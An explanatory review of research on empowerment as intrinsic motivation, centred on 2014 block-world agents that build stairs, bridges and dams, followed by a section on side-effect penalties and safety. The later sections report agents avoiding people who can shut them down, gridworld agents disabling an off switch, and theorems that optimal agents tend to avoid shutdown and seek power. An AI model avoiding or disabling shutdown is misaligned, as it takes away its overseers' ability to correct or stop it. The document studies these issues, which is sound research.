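# Christoph Salge on agents that change their environment to gain empowerment

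## What is empowerment, and how did the agents calculate it?

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what it will later sense. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), by Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani, describes simulated agents in a small world of blocks loosely inspired by the computer game Minecraft. The agents had no task and received no reward, and their program only steered them towards situations with high empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani wanted to know whether such a drive could lead an agent to rebuild its surroundings, as beavers and people do. The agents did so, digging tunnels and building stairs, bridges and dams.

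Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when a person does something for its own sake. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the term for an internal quantity that an agent acts to increase without outside feedback. Many of these quantities concern learning. Jürgen Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity rewards an agent for meeting things that are new to it and that it can learn to predict, so the agent gets little reward once there is nothing left to learn. Empowerment depends only on what the agent could bring about from its current situation, not on its past. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, illustrate the intuition by noting that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open.

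Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). They had observed that very different creatures seek things that widen their options, such as money, rank in a group of chimpanzees, or mobility in the board game Othello (the number of moves open to a player), and they wanted one quantity to cover all such cases. Empowerment depends on how many different results an agent can reliably bring about and perceive, not on how many actions it has. An agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same perceived result has no control, so it is less empowered than an agent that can reliably bring about two results it can tell apart.

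### The definition

An agent acts, the action changes the world, and the changed world determines what the agent senses next. Klyubin and colleagues treated the route from action to later sensor reading as a communication channel, with the action as the message sent, the reading as the message received, and the world as the wire in between. Information theory already had a measure for such a wire. Channel capacity is the largest amount of information that a channel can carry reliably from input to output, and empowerment is the capacity of this particular channel:

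E = max over p(a) of I(S; A)

Here A is the agent's action, S is the sensor reading that follows, and p(a) is the probability with which the agent picks each action. I(S; A) is the mutual information between S and A, which measures how much the reading reveals about the action on average. It equals H(S) − H(S|A), which is the uncertainty about the reading before one knows the action minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows it. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* (2025) explains that how observations depend on actions stays fixed and only p(a) varies. The maximum is the mutual information for the p(a) that makes it largest.

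Without noise, every action has exactly one result, so knowing the action leaves no doubt about the reading and H(S|A) is zero. Empowerment is then the largest possible value of H(S). H(S) is largest when all reachable readings are equally likely, and for N equally likely readings it is log N. So empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. In an example from the 2014 study, an agent on an endless flat grid can move up, down, left or right. These four moves lead to four different places, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

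The maximum matters when several routes lead to the same place. If the agent can also stand still and has two steps, it has 25 sequences of actions but only 13 cells to end on, and five of the sequences bring it back to its starting point. If it chose each sequence with equal probability, its final position would carry about 3.54 bits of information about its choice. Choosing sequences so that all 13 cells are equally likely raises this to log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits, which is the agent's two-step empowerment.

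The number of steps is called the horizon, and in the 2014 study it was 15. Nothing beyond the horizon affects empowerment. On an open grid, empowerment rises slowly as the horizon grows, but Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, note that it jumps when the horizon first reaches something like an object the agent can manipulate.

A designer also has to decide which features of the resulting world count as different outcomes. In *Empowerment* (2005), the other founding paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two are the same if one looks only at the page, but not if one also feels one's hands. The choice of what an agent senses can change its empowerment considerably. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, an agent with five steps on an open grid has an empowerment of 5.93 bits.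 With a pushable box nearby, this rises to as much as 7.79 bits if the agent senses the box's position as well as its own. If it doesn't sense the box, its empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere. The 2014 agents counted only their own position, so outcomes that differed only elsewhere in their world counted as the same.

### What an agent could do and what it does

Empowerment is a property of a situation and does not predict what the agent will do in it. Klyubin and colleagues compare the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the body that remains, the "empty shell". The distribution p(a) that achieves the maximum is used only in the calculation, and the agent does not act on it. It can give weight to many action sequences that end badly, because the agent could still perform them.

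The agents choose their actions by a separate rule, greedy maximisation. An agent calculates the empowerment of each situation it could reach with one action, then takes the action that leads to the highest value. A person who followed this rule might walk to a crossroads, because many roads lead away from it, and then stay there. In the block world, a situation includes the position of every block, so an agent can increase its empowerment by walking or by moving blocks. The rule applies equally to both, so an agent may build things even though empowerment only measures the options it has, whether or not it uses them.

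Newer papers keep the definition and refine the vocabulary. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) describes empowerment as independent of the agent's current policy, its rule for choosing actions. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the maximum above, from effective empowerment, the information an agent transmits when it chooses action sequences in one particular way. It also studies a closed-loop version, in which later actions may respond to what the agent senses along the way. The 2014 study used the open-loop version, which fixes all fifteen actions in advance. This restriction made no difference for those agents, because their world had no randomness and they could predict it perfectly, so they would have learned nothing new by sensing along the way.

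### From the formula to a move

To compute empowerment, an agent needs a forward model, which is a way to predict the results of its actions. Salge and colleagues gave their agents a perfect one, the simulation itself, along with full knowledge of every block's current state. They deliberately left out learning because they wanted to study the effects of the empowerment drive, but this is a large simplification. They point out that an agent with a half-learned model may treat gaps in its model as noise in the environment and avoid places it has not explored.

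The standard agent had twelve actions. It could move in four directions, or reach into any of the six neighbouring cells to take a block or put one down, depending on whether it was already carrying one. It could also wait, or destroy the block it carried. On every turn the program did the following:

1. It simulated each of the twelve actions and kept the resulting state of the world.
2. From each resulting state it ran 1,000 random sequences of fifteen actions.
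3. It noted where the agent stood at the end of each sequence, as three coordinates, and ignored the rest of the world.
4. It counted the distinct end positions. The logarithm of that count was the estimated empowerment of the state.
5. It carried out the action whose resulting state had the highest estimate, and chose at random if several tied.

Then the next turn began from scratch. The agent never searched for the best place within fifteen steps and planned a route to it. It used the fifteen steps only to grade the twelve states immediately ahead. (The logarithm, incidentally, has no influence on the choice, since the highest count also has the highest logarithm.)

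This procedure, sparse sampling, takes about 180,000 simulated steps per turn. A full count would have to run 12¹⁵ sequences, about 1.5 × 10¹⁶, for each of the twelve states, so the sample covers roughly one sequence in fifteen trillion. Such a small sample can still be useful because there are far fewer possible outcomes than sequences. The largest of the three worlds in the study had 168 cells, so an agent could end up in at most 168 places. And because there is no noise, one sequence that reaches a cell proves that the agent can reach it.

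### How much the sample misses

If a fraction p of all sequences leads to a certain position, the chance that at least one of m random sequences finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With the study's 1,000 samples, the agent has about a 63% chance of finding a position that one sequence in 1,000 reaches, and about a 10% chance if only one in 10,000 reaches it. Sampling may miss some positions, but every position it finds is reachable, so the estimate is never too high.

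The estimate falls further short when the sequences spread more unevenly over the outcomes. Salge and colleagues tested this with made-up distributions over ten outcomes, all with the same true empowerment of log 10. When the ten outcomes were equally likely, well under 50 samples gave a good estimate. In a lopsided case, 91% of sequences led to one outcome and 1% to each of the other nine. By the formula above, 100 samples would then find fewer than seven of the ten on average.

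Adding up the discovery probabilities of all the positions gives the expected number of positions the sample will find. The 2014 paper presents this sum, its Equation 12, as an approximation because a single sample cannot discover two positions at once. That reasoning is mistaken, because expected values add up whether or not the events depend on one another. For independent samples, the sum is therefore exact. With m = 1, it is the sum of all the p's, which is 1, as it should be. The approximation comes in the next step, where the paper uses the logarithm of the average count in place of the average of the logarithms. With two equally likely outcomes and two samples, the first is about 0.58 bits and the second is 0.5. The agents were unaffected because they compared actual counts.

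The sampling affected the agents' behavior in ways that don't follow from the definition of empowerment. Two actions with nearly equal values could switch rank from one sample to the next, so agents with the same starting point took different paths. Salge and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an agent with exact values can get stuck where every available action leads to a slightly worse state, even if a much better one is a few steps away. A little noise in the values can help it escape.

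The sampled agents also preferred outcomes that they could reach in many ways. Exact empowerment counts a position once, whether one action sequence leads there or a billion do, but a sample of 1,000 sequences will hardly ever include a position that only one sequence reaches. Positions at the edge of the horizon, which only a few precise sequences reach, mostly drop out of the count, so the agent responds more strongly to changes close by. The 2014 paper describes these effects as plausible and attractive, but not designed. The experiments therefore tested empowerment together with a particular way of estimating it, and an agent with an exact count might have built something else.

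### Narrow passages

The same bias can make the agent miss the best option altogether. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a narrow bridge to a much larger area. Crossing would greatly increase the agent's empowerment, but it has to begin with four specific actions in a row. With twelve options at each step, only one random sequence in 20,736 starts with those four. Nearly all the samples stay on the platform or end in the lava, so the larger area has little effect on the empowerment estimate.

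Salge, Christian Guckelsberger, Rodrigo Canaan and Tobias Mahlmann replaced blind sampling with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It stores the action sequences already tried as branches of a tree and spends more effort on the branches that have scored well. UCT is the standard formula for dividing effort between these branches and less explored ones. Their version scores a branch by how many different end positions it leads to per visit, and adds a small bonus for branches the search has visited less often. When the agent reaches its computing limit, it takes the action whose branch has collected the most distinct positions.

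They added three modifications. The first gives a branch extra credit for positions that none of its sibling branches has found. The second counts the positions the agent passes through as well as those where it ends up, so the result differs somewhat from empowerment proper. The third tries every possible final action instead of a single one.

For the main test, they generated 1,000 random worlds in a very similar block world and shortened the horizon to four steps so they could compare every method with an exhaustive count. They then repeatedly halved the budget of forward-model calls (simulated actions). The tree searches, especially the modified ones, picked the best action more often than random sampling did on small budgets, but the gap narrowed close to the full budget.

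The difference was larger in the bridge test. With a ten-step horizon and at most 10,000 forward-model calls, enough for about a thousand sequences, random sampling chose the step towards the bridge in 2% of 100 runs. The search with all three modifications chose it in 52%. Tree search without the modifications also stayed below 5%. Most of the improvement came from counting positions along the way and trying every final action. If only one of the twelve actions leads towards the bridge, picking an action at random would choose it about 8% of the time. The sampled estimates may therefore have made the agent less likely to choose the bridge, perhaps because so many random sequences that start on a narrow bridge end in lava.

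## What did the agents build, and why?

The block world is a small grid in which each cell is empty or contains earth or the agent. The agent can take, place or destroy blocks, but it carries only one at a time and cannot make new ones. If it walks into a single block with free space above, it climbs on top, but a wall two blocks high stops it. The agent falls one cell per turn when nothing is under it. Earth blocks don't fall, so the agent can leave one hanging in the air.

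Salge and Polani (2013), in *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation*, described a pilot with an empowerment-driven agent in a world of 3×3×10 cells, with earth in the lower five levels. After about 100 steps, the agent had built a staircase that let it reach the upper levels. An agent that chose its actions at random left the earth almost unchanged. In a world full of earth, the empowerment-driven agent dug tunnels.

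### One program, three bodies

In the first 2014 experiment, Salge and colleagues ran the same program in three bodies. The climber followed the rules above. The non-climber could not step up onto a block. The flyer could also move straight up and down, and didn't fall. Each agent started in the middle of the surface of a 3×3×8 world, on top of five levels of earth, and acted for 1,000 turns.

The climber usually dug down, then used the blocks to build a staircase towards the upper levels. The hole usually worked as a staircase too. Its behaviour varied more than the other two agents', and it often stepped back and forth between two cells. Salge and colleagues think many of its actions had nearly the same empowerment, so chance differences between samples decided which one it took.

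For the flyer, blocks were only obstacles. It dug down by taking the block below it, moving down and destroying the block, which required three turns per level. Once the shaft was clear, it could move through it at one level per turn. It reliably cleared the middle of the world but often left the corners standing, because the gain from removing them was too small to draw it away from the centre.

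The non-climber usually stayed where it was. If it had taken the block under its feet, it would have dropped into a pit and never got out. Its empowerment estimate still included underground cells, because it could have dug its way to them, and staying on the surface kept that option open. Counting those cells is correct by the definition of empowerment, even though the agent could make the descent only once and in practice never used more than the nine surface cells.

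Kim and Polani, in *Exploring Empowerment as a Basis for Quantifying Sustainability* (2009), had already described this problem. They imagine a robot that can travel a distance d on one battery charge. At the charging station, its empowerment includes every place up to d away, but if it goes further than d/2 it cannot get back. They therefore proposed sustainable empowerment, which counts an outcome only if the agent can also return from it:

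E_sust(n, s) = log₂ (number of states that the agent can reach from s within n steps and from which it can return to s within n steps)

They tried this on a simulated landscape with a steep ridge that the agent could climb down but not up. Ordinary empowerment was highest on the ridge, because the agent could descend on either side. Sustainable empowerment there was more than two bits below its maximum, so the agent had less than a quarter as many destinations it could return from as it had in the best positions.

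Salge and colleagues mention this measure but did not use it. It would reduce the non-climber's count to the nine surface cells, or about 3.17 bits. It might also weaken the agent's reason to stay on the surface, because in a pit one level down the agent could clear the surrounding earth and reach nine cells there too.

Kim and Polani distinguish two kinds of return, restoring the whole environment and restoring only what the agent senses. In the block world, an agent that has destroyed a block can never restore the whole environment, but it can often walk back to the cell it started from. The 2014 agents counted only their own position, so by the second standard they could destroy any number of blocks and still return.

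### Whom does the new world suit?

Salge and colleagues then tested whether the rebuilt worlds suited their builders in particular. On each turn of a typical run, they estimated the agent's empowerment, then put each of the other two bodies in the same spot and estimated its empowerment too.

The climber's empowerment rose until about turn 700, when the climber more or less settled at the top of its staircase. At turn 1,000, both other bodies had less empowerment there than the climber. Their empowerment had varied wildly during the run, and between turns 500 and 600 the climber's world happened to suit the flyer well too. The flyer quickly reached high empowerment in a world that suited the other two poorly. The non-climber changed little, and even in its own world it had the lowest empowerment of the three. The other two had less empowerment in that world than in the worlds they had rebuilt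 for themselves.

The climber had more empowerment than the flyer in the climber's world and less in the flyer's, so neither body has more empowerment everywhere. The non-climber's body, though, does seem worse in most worlds.

However, some of the climber's advantage in this test may have come from its position. The test put the other bodies exactly where the builder stood, and the climber was standing at the top of its own stairs. To isolate the effect of position, one would have to compare the bodies from many starting cells in the same finished world.

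Salge and colleagues consider the distinction between walking and building central. In earlier work, an empowerment-driven agent gained empowerment by walking to a central spot in a maze. Formally, walking and building are the same kind of action, since both change the state of the world, which includes the agent's position. To tell them apart, Salge and colleagues imagine removing the agent and putting another one somewhere in the same world. The new agent can use the stairs the first one built in the block world, but it gains nothing from the first agent's walk in the maze.

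In the pilot, Salge and Polani expected that an agent that improved the world for itself would also improve it for others, so a group might build together like insects making a hive. The substitution test suggests that this depends on the agents' bodies, since a staircase helps another climber but gets in a flyer's way. The 2014 paper accordingly limits the benefit to a second agent with a similar body. Even with similar bodies, the argument works best if the second agent arrives after the builder has finished. Two agents building at once might take apart each other's work, and Salge and colleagues point out that unpredictable neighbours act as noise, which lowers empowerment.

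### A bridge without a plan

The other two experiments used only the climber and added lava, which kills an agent in any of the six neighbouring cells. In the second experiment, a line of lava divided a 5×6×5 world into a small part and a larger one, and the agent started in the small part. It usually took a block of earth from one cell away from the lava, used it to bridge the lava and crossed to the larger part. In the run that Salge and colleagues illustrate, the agent had built the bridge within 50 turns.

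The agent chose one action at a time and had not set itself the goal of reaching the other side, though an observer might think it had. It could still build the bridge because its estimates covered the 15 steps after each action. Once the agent has a block, some random sequences of actions involve carrying it to the lava, putting it down and crossing to places the agent couldn't otherwise reach. With the block in place, the agent gets across in far more sequences. The estimate therefore rises at each stage, so an agent that always takes the best next step ends up building a bridge.

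Nearly all the agents built a bridge right away and then did different things. Salge and colleagues suggest that the bridge brought a larger gain than the holes and staircases that followed. The rising estimates were essential. When the agent in the 2018 test had to make four specific moves along an existing bridge before it gained anything, the same kind of sampling almost never found them.

The program contained no penalty for death. A dead agent's commands no longer move it, so every sequence of actions ends in the same cell. With only one possible outcome, its empowerment is the logarithm of one, which is zero. A fatal action therefore gets the lowest possible score, and the agent avoids it as long as another action leaves it more than one place to go.

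### Three answers to spreading lava

In the third experiment, the lava started above the ground in one corner of an 8×3×7 world and could spread into neighbouring cells every fifth turn. The agent started in another corner. Every run began the same way, so the runs differed only because of the random sampling.

At first the lava made little difference. The agent moved towards the middle, dug and placed blocks, and its estimates for the various actions all lay between about 55 and 65 reachable positions, close enough for chance in the sampling to decide between them. From about turn 10, the estimates fell as the lava cut off more of the world. What the agent did next depended on the blocks it had already moved, and it usually ended up with one of three solutions:

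- **An island.** This was the most common solution. The agent put down a block at the level of the lava and climbed onto it. Sometimes it joined several blocks with small bridges, and sometimes it just stood on a single block and did nothing more. After about turn 40, the estimates split into separate groups, with fatal actions such as stepping off the island far below the rest.
- **A cave.** This came second. The agent dug a hole, covered it with a block and excavated tunnels below. In the run that Salge and colleagues plotted, all its estimates dropped very low around turn 40, when it had just gone underground, and then recovered strongly as it dug. From time to time one action scored zero, because the agent was standing right under the roof and could have let the lava in.
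- **A dam.** The agent completed a barrier or trench from changes it had mostly made by chance, and so kept part of the surface. Around turn 30 this stopped the lava and steadied the estimates, apart from low values for actions that would have broken the dam.

In about 50 trials, no agent died. But the most common solution, the island, wasn't the best by the agent's own measure, because it left the agent with less empowerment than the cave did. An agent on a single block surrounded by lava has very few safe moves and can no longer get to where it could have dug tunnels. Always taking the best next step kept the agents alive but could leave them stuck in a poor position.

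### How strong is the evidence?

The experiments show that the empowerment drive can produce this kind of building, but they provide much less evidence of how often it does. Salge and colleagues illustrate their results with representative worlds and typical runs, and they list the three solutions to the lava in order of frequency without giving counts. They also don't report how many times they ran the first two experiments. Their finding of no deaths in about 50 trials is more informative, though it is still compatible with a true death rate of up to about 6% at the 95% confidence level.

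The conditions were also very favourable. The three worlds were small, with 72, 150 and 168 cells. The agent knew every block and could predict the lava perfectly, nothing happened at random, and no other agent interfered. So avoiding death mostly meant not taking actions the agent had just simulated and found to be fatal. An agent that had to learn what lava does would face a much harder problem.

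The 2014 block-world experiments didn't include a randomly acting agent for comparison. The pilot did, but only in a world without lava. A comparison with an agent that aims only to stay alive would be more useful. Salge and colleagues accept that a large penalty for touching lava would probably also have kept an agent away from it, but they argue that such an agent would have had no reason to enlarge its cave or build bridges between islands. That seems plausible, though they didn't test it.

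The agents counted only their own position when measuring empowerment, so more empowerment meant more places they could reach. This also makes the stairs and tunnels they built less surprising. Salge and colleagues expect that an agent that also sensed the blocks around it might build other things. The result is interesting because a single rule, with no mention of stairs, bridges or lava, led to suitable structures in several different situations.

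### Learning to build

The year after the 2014 study, support came from a quite different method. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that saw only the pixels of an image and had no perfect simulator for estimating empowerment. One neural network proposed sequences of actions. Another looked at the situation before and after a sequence and guessed which actions had come in between. If it can guess well, the outcome must contain a lot of information about the actions. This gives a lower limit on the mutual information:

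I(a; s′ | s) ≥ H(a | s) + E[log q(a | s′, s)]

Here a is the sequence of actions, s and s′ are the situations before and after it, and q is the probability that the second network assigns to the correct sequence. Training raises the right-hand side, which then estimates empowerment.

Their agent looked only five steps ahead, a third of the horizon used in 2014, and also chose one action at a time. In one maze, lava flowed from a source at the bottom and would eventually have filled everything. The agent could save itself only by walling off the entrance to a corridor, and it did so. In another test, it used bricks to stop lava flowing in a corridor. These results suggest that the defensive building did not depend on perfect knowledge or on the 2014 sampling method. But the evidence is again thin, because the main text shows example runs and gives no success rates.

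The method has also proved hard to scale up. *Scaling Empowered Agents*, from October 2026, reimplemented it because no public code existed. In two simulated tasks with a four-legged robot, training was unstable and the robot hardly moved. The paper did not repeat the lava maze experiments, so it doesn't overturn the 2015 result.

### Houses in Crafter

*Scaling Empowered Agents* also contains the most ambitious building experiment so far. It uses a fast version of Crafter, a Minecraft-like game in which a player gathers resources, makes tools and has to eat, drink and fend off enemies. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) had used a modified Crafter to study how people and agents explore when nobody tells them about the game's achievements.

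The 2026 system learns two policies. The first learns a range of skills, which are ways of behaving that an observer could tell apart by their results. The more of these skills the agent can carry out from a state, the higher that state's estimated empowerment. The second policy learns to move towards states with high estimates. In each episode, the agent seeks empowerment for 100 steps and then carries out one skill for up to 900.

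After a billion training steps, the agent reached seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier result for exploration without external rewards. It collected materials, made tools, and avoided or killed zombies and skeletons. Early in training, it also built what the paper calls a house, a shelter of plants and crafting tables, when enemies appeared at night. In a comparison that was missing in 2014, an agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting.

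*Scaling Empowered Agents* cites the 2014 study as the earlier, simpler demonstration of such building. The 2014 agents counted the positions they could reach and built things that let them reach more, but the Crafter agents counted only the contents of their inventory. (The designers left out health and hunger so that the agent wouldn't learn skills such as lowering its own health.) Placing a plant or a table changes the inventory directly, so an agent might do it for that reason alone, even if the resulting wall gave it no protection. The paper also lists house-building among the skills that the agent carries out after it has gathered empowerment, which makes it less clear that the house itself raised the agent's empowerment. The evidence consists of selected episodes from five training runs, with no count of how often houses appeared. One could test whether the house raises empowerment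 by comparing the agent's estimated empowerment with and without it.

In another experiment in the same paper, a simulated gripper could move three cubes, and only the cubes' positions counted. The gripper learned to move close to the cubes and stay there, and its skills then knocked them in different directions. So an agent that can control objects may simply keep them within reach. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which an agent keeps playing with a switch because the switch has many settings and responds predictably. Other agents might disturb it and drive it away, but each agent might instead settle on its own toy.

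Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) extended empowerment to several agents in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. They found characteristic forms of organisation in a pair of agents joined by a tendon and in a simulated flock. These agents coordinate their movements but do not rebuild their surroundings. No one seems to have tested the jointly built hive that Salge and Polani imagined in 2013 yet.

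## Does an agent that seeks its own empowerment cause harmful side effects?

The 2014 paper is about intrinsic motivation and does not discuss safety. But its results are relevant to a problem that safety researchers call side effects, which are changes to the world that an agent's objective leaves out but others may care about.

An agent that seeks empowerment avoids changes that would trap it, which is why the non-climber left the ground under its feet intact. But it can still harm others, because it doesn't account for losses that fall only on them. The flyer would have destroyed the same blocks even if another agent had needed them as stairs.

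### A block in a corridor

A small example, not taken from the literature, illustrates how much depends on what the agent senses. A corridor has four cells, numbered 1 to 4. The agent is in cell 2 and a block fills cell 3. On each turn the agent can move one cell, wait, or destroy a block next to it. It chooses actions by greedily maximising empowerment, as in the 2014 study, with a horizon of two steps after its current action.

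Suppose the agent counts only its own position. If it waits, it can reach cells 1, 2 and 3 (the last by destroying the block and stepping forward). If it destroys the block now, it can reach all four cells, so it does.

Now suppose the agent counts its position together with the state of the block. If it waits, it has five possible outcomes: cell 1 or 2 with the block intact, or cell 1, 2 or 3 with the block gone. If it destroys the block, it has only four, because the block is gone in all of them, so it waits.

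| Action now | Outcomes, counting position only | Outcomes, counting position and block |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 5 |
| Destroy the block | 4 | 4 |
| Move to cell 1 | 2 | 3 |

Changing the sensor reverses the agent's decision. But even in the second case, the agent spares the block only because it can still destroy an intact block, regardless of whether anyone else needs the block.

An agent that senses the block may still destroy it. For example, the agent might be in a dead end one cell long, with the block in the only neighbouring cell and three free cells just beyond it. Destroying the block then leaves five outcomes, while waiting leaves three, even though the agent counts the block.

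The result also depends on the horizon. With a horizon of three steps in the original corridor, an agent that counts only positions can reach all four cells whether it waits or destroys the block, so the two actions tie. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner objects more generally that empowerment can jump when the horizon changes and that the choice of horizon is arbitrary.

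### Penalising empowerment

Some safety researchers first considered empowerment as something to keep low. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they could not list everything else the robot should leave alone. One suggestion was to penalise influence in general, which would give a cleaning robot a reason not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it had no plan to use the water there. Empowerment was the best-known measure of such influence.

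Amodei and colleagues immediately pointed out that a plain penalty would not work, for three reasons:

- A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds at most one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not press it.
- If someone nearby writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is as high as it can be, though its effect on the world may be tiny.
- An agent could lower its empowerment by breaking the vase now, since it would then no longer have the option of breaking it later.

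The third problem occurs in the corridor. Suppose a task keeps the agent in cell 2, and the agent can sense the block. Destroying the block lowers the agent's count from five to four, so a penalty on empowerment would favour destroying it. An agent that maximises empowerment over positions also destroys the block, because this raises its empowerment.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments by Jan Leike and colleagues, mentions the narrower idea of minimising only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment. The measures that became standard in this research instead compared what an agent could reach with what it could have reached otherwise.

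### Measures designed to limit side effects

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give an agent a reward for its task and subtract a penalty for what it has put out of reach:

penalty = (1/|S|) × sum over all states s of max(R(s′; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of possible states of the world, s_t is the current state and s′ is a baseline state. R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain and immediate). The max means that only losses of reachability count.

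In the corridor, with waiting as the baseline and no discount for time, the agent could eventually reach six states. If it destroys the block, it can no longer reach the two states in which the block is intact and the agent is in cell 1 or 2. Relative reachability penalises this loss whatever else the agent gains. Empowerment compares only totals, so a new outcome can make up for a lost one. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place. The vase will break at the end of the belt, but the agent's empowerment could stay the same.

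The baseline mattered as much as the measure. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the world with its starting state, the agent took sushi off a belt to stop a person from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When they compared it with a world in which the agent had never acted, some agents rescued a vase for a reward and then put it back on the belt so that it would break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems. They expect that maximising empowerment would discourage irreversible side effects but encourage interference like taking the sushi. The 2014 agents interfered in a similar way when they built dams against lava, although nobody in that experiment wanted the lava to flow.

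Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea as attainable utility preservation. Their agent has a main reward and a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each action, it works out how well it could still do on each auxiliary reward and compares that with doing nothing:

penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

Q_i(s, a) is the largest discounted sum of auxiliary reward i that the agent could collect after taking action a in state s. The agent maximises its main reward minus the scaled penalty. The auxiliary rewards can be random and need not involve vases or people, because breaking things tends to change how well an agent could do at many unrelated goals. In one small gridworld, five random rewards were enough to prevent the side effect. Unlike relative reachability, this penalty counts gains as well as losses.

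Both measures still depend on how the designer describes the world. If the description of the corridor leaves out the block, relative reachability without a time discount measures no loss when the agent destroys the block.

### Where side-effect research stands now

These tests used tiny grid worlds, but much of the recent work concerns language-model agents that act through software tools. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the form of Turner's penalty but replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers, such as smaller language models, and adjust the penalty's strength as errors occur.

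Other methods restrict the tools directly. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 such tools, traces past incidents to agents that could take irreversible actions, including sending emails, running code and changing databases. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes testing agents with simulated tools, giving each tool call only the permissions it needs, and blocking calls that would be hard to undo. These methods still involve judging whether an action can be reversed, but they don't require counting everything the agent could reach.

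The older measures also miss some effects on people. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that a state can remain reachable while a bystander loses any influence over whether it occurs, a loss that measuring the bystander's empowerment would detect.

### An agent that avoids its off switch

A switched-off agent has zero empowerment, like one killed by lava. This gives an agent that seeks empowerment a reason to avoid anyone who can switch it off.

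Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, simulated a robot that shuts down automatically within a certain distance of a person. They mapped the robot's empowerment at every position in a room with obstacles, using 2,000 random movements to represent what the person might do over the next three steps. The robot's empowerment was zero within the shutdown distance. Just outside it, empowerment depended on the robot's model of how the person would move. With a more accurate model, which predicted that the person would head for the upper left, the area of low empowerment shifted in that direction and its edge became sharper. The robot could then stay fairly close without losing much empowerment, as long as it stayed behind the person.

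The simulation produced maps rather than a moving robot, but a robot that maximised its empowerment would keep away from the person who could stop it. Salge and Polani present this behaviour as useful self-preservation, in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must protect its own existence. They consider automatic shutdown crude, because stopping a robot in the middle of a vital job can also hurt someone. Their robot could not disable the shutdown mechanism. If it could, the same objective would favour doing so, because every position near a person would then offer more empowerment.

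A robot that seeks empowerment will not always avoid people. Salge and Polani note that it could be attracted to a person who repairs it, provided its model predicts far enough ahead. They also describe a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game that kept out of the player's line of fire. Its model assigned equal probability to all the player's actions, including shooting the companion. The companion was less likely to flee once its designers made it assume that the player would never kill it. This assumption works in a game, but the equivalent for a robot with an off switch would be that nobody will press the switch. A robot that could predict people accurately would be able to detect when that was false.

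Turner and colleagues decided to penalise gains with this problem in mind. If an agent expects to be shut down unless it acts, then escaping shutdown increases what it can achieve compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not count that increase. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld with an off switch, using a baseline in which the agent never acts. Agents using versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that penalised only losses disabled the switch, while agents using versions that penalised any change left it alone.

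Penalising gains also discourages useful changes, and it is not enough by itself to prevent harmful side effects. Turner and colleagues trained one version of their agent without a model of the world. It failed their off-switch test because it compared acting with not acting over a single step, and the shutdown came later.

### The power-seeking theorems

The agents that Salge and colleagues built seek options because that is their objective. A separate debate, about power-seeking, concerns agents that have some other objective and seek options as a means to it. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals would lead agents to seek the same means, such as resources or survival.

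Turner and another group of co-authors gave this claim a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_R(s) − R(s)]

The reward function R assigns a value to every state, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. V_R(s) is the most reward an agent could collect starting from s, with reward discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each later step. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

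Their theorem compares two actions that lead into separate regions. Suppose the first region contains a copy of every future available in the second, identical except for the names of the states. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its values among the states favour the first action as the second.

For example, suppose an agent chooses between shutdown and three other states, and stays forever in the one it picks. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states, and shutdown has the highest reward in only six. In the other 18, the best choice is to stay on. Turner and his co-authors conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, and conjecture that such agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

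In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorem does not establish a danger to humanity. Power in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to help people would also seek it, and an agent that avoids shutdown need not disempower everyone.

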